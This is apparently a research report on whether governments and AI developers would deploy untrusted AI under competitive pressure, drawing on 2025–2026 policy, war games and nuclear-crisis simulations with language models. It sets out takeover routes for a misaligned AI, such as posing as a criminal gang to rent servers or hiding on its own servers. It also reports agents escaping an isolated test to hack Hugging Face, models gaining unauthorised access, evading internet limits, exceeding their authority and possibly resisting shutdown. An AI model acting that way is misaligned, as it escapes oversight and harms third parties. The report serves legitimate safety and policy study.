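Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. He finds it easier to imagine the AI posing as a criminal gang that wants to rent servers. A government deceived this way would not be gambling on an untrusted AI, because it wouldn't know it was dealing with one. Shulman replies that the AI could make a reasonable case for itself. It might give up little by treating its partners well, and its promises would have some credibility. But it could not bind itself to keep them, and what happened to the Spaniards' allies is a good reason for a government to refuse.

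Another objection is that the AI may not have much to offer. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of Gloor's essay, Vinding (2018) thinks it unlikely that one team's system would be far more capable than its competitors' systems, let alone than the rest of the economy combined. If open models are only about four months behind, an escaped AI would be offering a government capabilities it could download for free a few months later. Getting them early would matter a great deal to a government about to lose its capital city, but much less to one that could wait.

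The head start would matter more if AI progress suddenly accelerated. In 2018, Vinding doubted that it would, because people were already using their best computers to build better ones and this had not caused runaway growth. But AI did much less of that work then. Rendall and colleagues now say AI coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering, and they think an early form of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible. Vinding's other doubts don't depend on the speed of progress. He argues that it would be extremely difficult to direct all of a system's abilities towards one perverse goal, and that trying to take over the world would usually be a bad way to achieve a modest goal.

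The deal would also be hard to hide if it involved a lot of hardware. Shulman notes that giant data centres are limited in number and identifiable. A new one in North Korea would attract attention, and other countries could try to block its supply of chips or destroy it before the AI made the country too dangerous to attack.

Gloor and Shulman both allow that a misaligned AI might never need a weak patron. Gloor lists an offer to such a patron among the AI's backup plans. Shulman thinks an AI that had secretly taken over its servers could benefit from staying there while its owners kept supplying it with chips and eventually robots. It would have reason to act sooner if it expected its owners to discover it or replace it with a newer model. As long as it stayed hidden, the danger would lie with the frontrunner, which has the most computers.

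Shulman also explains why a frontrunner might supply the robots knowingly. A country that is a year or two ahead can refuse to build an automated army that might overthrow it, because it still has time. When its rivals come close, its leaders may decide to take the risk. A rival that can match the frontrunner's models within months may still need years to match its factories and data centres, so how close the race seems to those leaders will depend on whether they compare models or infrastructure.

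## How the leading AI developers and governments have acted under competition

The actions of AI companies and governments in 2025 and 2026 show how frontrunners behave under competition, although none of them has yet faced a rival about to gain a decisive advantage.

### Doubts about today's systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but it was not an attempt to seize power either.

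Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. By September it had identified four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, according to an article in Chinese state media, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents resulted from misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back. The critic Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* alongside the company's reply.

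In its formal assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that it has missed. But the company lists several ways it could be wrong. The models might act covertly better, or recognise tests more often, than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. METR questioned the method behind the assessment but agreed that the risk was low.

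Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warns that the company's models could resist shutdown, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Companies list even remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of real alarm. Protos also reports that in September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 25%. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds are not fixed and that developers can make the danger very small by choosing well. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

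These systems are therefore untrusted by their makers' own account. But Anthropic thinks today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so using them is a much smaller gamble than the one a losing leader might take. The gamble grows as companies give the systems more to do.

### AI systems that do AI research

Companies have gone furthest in handing work to AI in their own research. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. IFP, an American think tank, describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for the humans.

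Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could do all their research by 2028. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does over 99% of this work by 2032. It is unclear whether automation has sped up progress so far. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show faster improvement with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

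Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why enlisting AI this way is dangerous. A misaligned model that a company uses widely could manipulate how the company trains its next models and the evidence about whether those models are safe. The company might then hand over more power because the evidence looked good.

Under the policy, Anthropic would consider its research automated if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI seemed to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 it clarified that AI would not meet the second test by keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. So a company could depend heavily on AI researchers without meeting that test.

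### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Some of its models had come close to a danger threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it, which made it harder to persuade others to act. On safeguards, a RAND report had found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

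Anthropic also explicitly cited competition as a reason for weakening its promise. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore responding to a decline it expected, as theories of preventive war predict a worried leader would.

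The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) already included an appendix on competitors, which now governs when the company must delay. The appendix concerns models capable enough to automate AI research.

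| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | To delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing firm, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

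This matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader is careful when far ahead and takes more risk when a rival is close. The company's firm promises cover the two safer situations, but in the most dangerous one the public has to rely on the company's judgement at the time.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. If both companies use this freedom, a single careless competitor, even one that is not in the lead, could make the whole field less safe.

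### Protecting the American lead

When asked in September 2026 whether he would support slowing AI development, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned the same month that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

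Amodei is more worried about AI than Trump is, but he also wants to stay ahead of China. In January he called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a May 2026 paper on how the competition might look in 2028, his company, Anthropic, argued that democracies had to lead and that their main task was to avoid squandering their advantage.

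The figures in Anthropic's paper do not suggest that the United States is in decline. The paper cites an analysis in which Huawei falls even further behind Nvidia in computing capacity by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic feared that America would give away its lead, partly through smuggled chips and Chinese use of foreign data centres. A government can respond to that by enforcing its own rules better, without taking risks with an untrusted AI.

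In September, Amodei called for slower AI development but said democracies should slow down only as much as they could without letting China catch up. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead. If China kept its present pace, his condition would allow a delay of at most 6 to 12 months, or less if he wanted to keep some of the lead. He also wants tighter export controls on chips, which could slow China and leave more time for caution.

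Trump thinks the lead is larger. In September he put it at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". IFP recommends extending the American lead to gain time to deal with automated research, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier proposal to race ahead and then use part of the lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned.

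The Pentagon has also wanted fewer limits on AI than its supplier Anthropic would accept. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei cites this dispute as one of the decisions that show his company is willing to make sacrifices for its principles. In September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

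The dispute is only partly about trust in AI. A ban on mass surveillance restricts what officials may order even an obedient system to do, and they may object simply because they want more freedom. Using autonomous weapons is closer to gambling on an untrusted AI, because people may be unable to correct a mistake in time.

### Pauses and delays

Both companies also slowed down in 2026, mostly after seeing their own systems misbehave.

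| Decision | Month (2026) | What prompted it | Length or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | August | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments | August | Unauthorised access by Claude | Several weeks |
| OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | September | An agent that got around limits on internet access | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
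| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority | A planned October release |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | November | No incident | At least six weeks |

The fourth decision is the strongest evidence against the idea that frontrunners will deploy whatever they have. OpenAI held back a finished product because it could not trust it, even though it had close competitors and a release date. But OpenAI was less cautious with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it rated the model as having reached its "critical" threshold for cyber danger, and two days later it began releasing it with some restrictions.

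Four of the five decisions followed visible failures. A misaligned model that behaved well until it had enough power would not have triggered those four, so they are weaker evidence of how developers and governments would respond to this most dangerous kind of system.

The last decision is different because Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one prompted it. Mathur reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Since leading American companies are often only a few months apart, none of the firm commitments in Anthropic's policy seems to have required the delay.

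Six weeks is about 23% of a six-month lead over China, about 12% of a 12-month lead, and almost half of a three-month lead over a rival company. The actual loss may be smaller, because starting training later may not delay the release by the same amount, and better security makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing the model.

These pauses show that caution has so far remained possible under close competition, but not what a frontrunner would do if a rival were about to overtake it for good. The pressure was still there in December, and in the Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) mentions reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

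### Calls for common limits

A company that wants to slow down loses less if its competitors slow down too. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. In September Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and safety talks with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also said he would support managing the pace.

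IFP points out that "pacing" can mean very little. Under IFP's version, a company that crossed a danger threshold would move people and computers from the riskiest research to safety work or useful products. Even then, AI might improve much faster than it does today.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators inside the company. Amodei had promised that it would do so whatever others did.

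Amodei went further that month and called for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without people. The law would let regulators block both the training and the release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable. This is stricter than a draft bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress, at least as Calvin described it. He complained that the bill overrode important state laws and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei may have changed his mind, or Calvin may have read the draft too harshly. Either way, a company can sincerely want rules for everyone and still prefer rules that suit it.

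The United States and China have also made modest agreements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November.

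They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions by AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account was vaguer. China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

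TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would check compliance or what counts as a major action. A commander might satisfy the agreement by approving an operation and then letting AI run it. Thorbecke calls the agreement the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation. It also doesn't appear to cover research inside AI companies, where the handover to AI has gone furthest.

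### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues find that China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of such a Chinese effort come "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States. They also see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. If China were racing recklessly, American leaders would have better reason to fear decline, and states close behind the leader would look more dangerous.

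In 2017 China's government set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can pursue that goal by putting AI into factories and consumer products, without risking everything on superintelligence.

China's chip purchases are ambiguous evidence of how soon it expects the race to end. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. A government that thought the race would end within two years would probably buy every good chip it could get, but it might also hold back for fear of depending on a rival that could cut off its supply. Smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China, so at least some Chinese buyers want more than they can get legally.

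Chinese officials mostly call for cooperation. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted a world organisation for AI in 2025, while the United States rejected international regulation. When Amodei proposed slowing down without losing the lead, China's foreign ministry accused people who talk that way of fearmongering and vicious competition. A country that is behind has an interest in restraining the leader, and Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown on those grounds.

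Actions that require Chinese developers to give something up are better evidence. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model and that Zhipu reviewed the security of a new model before releasing its weights in stages. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control, and Tencent published an 81-page safety document that included independent tests. These changes are recent. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only about 31 (3.6%) came with a safety report from the developer.

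In September the Chinese government added loss of control to the risks listed in its AI safety framework, and officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to be careful, since an AI that escapes control could threaten its rule. That should make the Party reluctant to rely on an AI it distrusts. In Goemans's account, a full dictator is similarly reluctant to risk everything to avoid a defeat he could survive.

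So there is little sign that China, the closest second, is preparing to gamble. That could still change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold. American efforts to preserve the lead may also make safety talks harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The News International, thinks the link between export controls and safety has made China reluctant to discuss either.

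### Lobbying, revenue and complacency

American leaders may talk about a race for reasons other than fear of losing it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used China to argue for contracts and against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. The data company Scale AI warned Congress about Chinese spending and won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In January 2025 its chief executive told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America had to win the AI war.

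People who lobby by warning about China may believe the warning, and officials who hear it often enough may become frightened even if the lobbyists are not. Transformer cites an Axios report that the Biden administration designed every move on AI to keep China from winning. An exaggerated threat could then lead governments to rush, as it did in the missile race of the 1950s.

Revenue explains some US decisions that fear of China does not. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under conditions, which brings in money but helps the rival that the administration says America must beat. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. On 16 November 2026, the government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including through data centres abroad, but the H200 remained on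 sale. Trump said that month that he was open to reasonable regulation of AI, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Chan thinks that Altman and Zuckerberg see the race mainly as an economic one. Anthropic has commercial pressures too. Calvin lists deals it has made for $500 billion of computing power, and it needs fast growth to pay for them. But Anthropic has also given up revenue, for instance by refusing to sell to companies based in China, and Chan thinks Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI sets him apart from Altman and Zuckerberg.

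A company's fear of decline is hard to separate from its pursuit of revenue. A developer that falls behind loses customers, then the money for computers and researchers, and may never catch up. Its nearest threat is another American company a few months behind, so it could feel this pressure even if China had no AI industry. Commercial motives can also encourage caution, because a company would struggle to sell a model that attacks strangers' computers.

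Judging by Trump's public statements, complacency best explains his refusal to slow down. In September he called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they warned about would not happen. If he believes this, he is overconfident rather than knowingly gambling on a system he distrusts. Amodei is closer to the leader described in the strong-state claim, since he takes the danger seriously and presses ahead, but he has also delayed his next model and asked for a law that would slow him down further.

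## War games, simulations and expert assessments of an AI race

No government has yet had to decide how to respond to a rival that is about to build a decisive AI system. Researchers have tried to predict that decision from theory and history, and by putting people or AI models in imaginary crises. Much of this work is about whether a frightened state would attack its rival's AI project. Enlisting an untrusted AI could be an alternative to such an attack.

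### How likely an attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might use force to gain the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or deny them to rivals. They examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Clark (2025) quotes their framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*.

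| Variable | An attack is more likely if leaders believe that |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and whoever gets it first will keep them |
| How well an attack would work | The rival's project depends on a few vulnerable sites |
| What an attack would cost | They can avoid escalation to a general war |
| Whether conflict is inevitable | The rival will fight them, or make excessive demands, once it is stronger |

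The shift in power depends on how quickly AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. A state that is behind can still hope to catch up if that takes years, but waiting looks much more dangerous if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves.

The framework suggests that attacks would be rare because a leader would usually need to hold several of these beliefs at once. A president who thinks a rival's AI will leave his country helpless may still hold back because an attack could start a nuclear war.

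Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive attack is more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which supports the claim about strong states. A state with AGI may be more likely to attack because it knows what it would lose and could use the AI to sabotage its rival's computers. If it distrusted the AI, using it this way would be the kind of gamble this report examines. But a state may never have a monopoly to defend, because open-weight models are only months behind the best systems.

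Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect sabotage to play a much larger role. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence that resembles nuclear mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply from RAND, argues that this threat is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war, and neither of those Gulf states has nuclear weapons.

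The reply's point about targets applies less to cyber attacks, which are cheaper and easier to deny. But a state that expected sabotage might rush to finish its AI first, perhaps by handing more of the research to AI systems it did not trust.

A laggard's case for attacking the leader is strongest if AI does most AI research. The best system would then produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage would keep growing. A laggard that saw this would conclude that it had to stop the leader soon or lose everything.

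On this reasoning, openness about AI progress could provoke an attack. Sarah Kreps disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states have to guess at each other's abilities, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Both arguments could be right, because accurate information should calm a rival that has overestimated the leader's advantage and alarm one that has underestimated it.

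A rival might also attack because it distrusts the leader's AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists takeover by a misaligned system among the reasons other states might fear an American superintelligence. Such a rival would be trying to stop the leader's gamble. American promises not to exploit the lead would do little to reassure it, because it would doubt that Americans could control the system.

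### Nuclear deterrence against a state with better AI

Trailing powers have less reason to attack or gamble if their nuclear weapons would still protect them from a rival with far better AI. Fearon, whose bargaining model underlies much work on preventive war, argues in a chapter of the same volume that the weapons would still protect them.

AI could end nuclear deterrence only by making possible either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. If it required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. Even at 99.99% per step, the strike would fail almost one time in ten, and the attacker could lose a city after a single failure.

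The defender can also make the task harder by adding decoys or moving its weapons unpredictably. Missile defence has a similar problem, because a state can deliver a nuclear weapon without a missile. Fearon mentions smuggling small devices into the enemy's country, the way criminals smuggle drugs, or launching unmanned underwater vehicles near its ports.

He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. North Korea has only 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion.

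If Fearon is right, a nuclear power can fall far behind in AI without risking conquest, so it has less need to gamble on an AI it distrusts. A losing side without nuclear weapons lacks that protection. Fearon expects AI to make armies more effective against opponents without them, although he guesses that it will help defenders more than attackers.

His argument may not reassure the leaders who would have to decide. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A state might attack or automate its nuclear forces because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

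Some of the countermeasures that would preserve deterrence are risky. Fearon suggests a state worried about interference could program its missiles before launch to need no further contact, though he admits this would be dangerous. He also mentions Russia's Poseidon torpedo. Deterrence might therefore survive partly because trailing powers give machines more control.

Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security through their own actions. His chapter addresses the danger from a rival with better AI. However, a state can deter its rival and still lose control of its own system. If that system controlled nuclear weapons, the features that protect the weapons from an enemy would also make it harder for anyone to regain control of them.

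### Protecting data centres and reassuring rivals

Making an attack less likely to succeed can discourage it. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Under this strategy, the United States would try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI rather than prioritise winning the race or slowing it down.

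Mueller's chapter groups the ways to avert an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something better than an attack. It is hard to threaten retaliation credibly for a cyber attack or an assassination if nobody can prove who did it. Offers could include sharing technology or being more open about what a project is doing.

Protection and reassurance can have different effects on whether a state enlists an untrusted AI. Suppose a trailing power expects a loss of 40 if its rival finishes a decisive AI. Attacking the rival has a 50% chance of averting that loss and a 20% chance of causing a general war, which would be a loss of 100. Enlisting its own untrusted AI has a 40% chance of averting the loss and a 20% chance of the AI turning on it, also a loss of 100. Under either option, if neither outcome occurs, the trailing power still loses 40, as it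 would by waiting.

| Situation (all numbers invented) | Attack | Enlist the AI | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's data centres are exposed | −32 | −36 | −40 | Attack |
| Protection cuts the attack's chance of success to 20% | −44 | −36 | −40 | Enlist the AI |
| Reassurance also cuts the loss from falling behind to 10 | −26 | −24 | −10 | Wait |

Protecting the data centres prevents the attack but doesn't remove the fear behind it, so the trailing power gambles on its own AI, which is the reckless deployment that Patell and Guest mention. Reassurance works better in this example because it makes waiting tolerable, but it is hard to make believable. Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantees are meant to solve that problem.

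A country with no chance of building frontier AI might instead ally itself with a superpower and hope that its patron wins. It would then depend on its patron to treat it well and to keep control of the AI. The country would be gambling on an untrusted system without using one itself, and it would have little influence over whether its patron deployed the system.

### Language models in nuclear crises

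Simulations can show how players behave when they are winning, declining or about to lose. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, in scenarios that included a resource dispute, fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival.

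In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's choice with a more extreme action, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

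Twelve games had an explicit deadline and nine did not. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It was passive without one and reached the level of using tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of its games, but a deadline raised that to 100%. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war and 900 is above the level for threatening strategic nuclear strikes.

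The last-minute nuclear gambles that Payne describes, by models that faced certain defeat, were less extreme than they first appear. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and accidents escalated both choices. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

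The leading player could also be complacent. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

In another game, Claude played a great power that was both declining and losing. On the fortieth and last turn, it called itself "the declining hegemon" and described its military position as catastrophic. It announced only nuclear posturing but chose to threaten a strategic strike. Supporters of either claim could cite this decision, because decline and defeat are hard to separate in this game.

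The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none did so in any game, even when losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

The results suggest that a deadline and the prospect of defeat matter more than a player's initial strength, though the sample is small. Even if deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, and the games were independent, there would be about a 3% chance that all six of its wins came in games with a deadline. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the effects of the deadlines can't be completely separated from those of the scenarios.

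Language models are also doubtful substitutes for human leaders. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, which may have made concessions less attractive than they would be to a leader who has to live with the result. None of the reported choices involved handing power to an untrusted AI.

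The results may be more useful as a warning about AI advisers. A losing leader often needs to be told to accept a settlement while he can still get one. An AI adviser that behaved like the models in these games would never suggest this, even if it had no hidden goals.

### Exercises with human players

RAND runs exercises in which people play American officials responding to imaginary AI crises. Girven describes 52 two-hour runs covering nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has now run hundreds of these simulations. Girven says the goal is to prepare decision-makers, not to predict what they will do.

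*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for help. The players had to recommend a response to the president.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

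This exercise is the most relevant of these to the claim about strong states, because the players represented a frontrunner that was afraid of losing its lead. It only partly supports that claim. Some of the players who wanted to accelerate may have seen a serious danger from AI but judged the danger from China to be worse, which would be a gamble. Others may have thought the AI was safe enough. The published findings do not separate the two groups or give the number of players who took each position.

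A US Army exercise comes closer to a decision about fielding an untrusted AI. In the scenario, as described by Breaking Defense, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027 has escalated into a cyber war. The enemy uses AI to launch attacks that keep adapting to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders can respond. Executives from 14 technology companies took part, along with US Cyber Command.

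Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation. He suggested there might be "a different risk appetite" during a conflict than in peacetime. A strong army under attack might therefore loosen its control over AI long before it expected to lose the war. But Pugh was asking a question, not reporting what the players chose, and an AI that defends computer networks needs much less authority than one that commands an army.

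AI 2027, the best-known story of a frontrunner's gamble, is a scenario that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In its "race" ending, the leading American company keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect is misaligned, because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The AI eventually takes over. A more hopeful ending, added later, starts from roughly the same premises. The scenario makes it easier to imagine a powerful state gambling on an untrusted AI, but it does not measure how often players in the exercises made that choice.

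Exercises like these can reveal options that planners have overlooked and arguments that officials find persuasive. They can't show how common a choice would be in a real crisis, because the designers decide which options exist and how frightening the scenario is. For example, a scenario that starts with a Chinese breakthrough will produce evidence about how frontrunners act under pressure rather than about what losing governments might do.

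To test this directly, organisers would offer the same untrusted AI to teams playing a frontrunner, a trailing power and a losing side. They would tell every team the same odds that the AI would help it or turn on it, and ask for a written assessment of the danger before the decision. The assessments would help to distinguish teams that knowingly gamble from those that underestimate the danger. Some teams should also have the chance to accept a tolerable defeat, since a losing side with no way out may choose differently.

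If losing teams enlisted the AI 60% of the time and leading teams 30%, such a test would need about 40 runs with each kind of team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The 52 runs that Girven describes averaged fewer than six per scenario.
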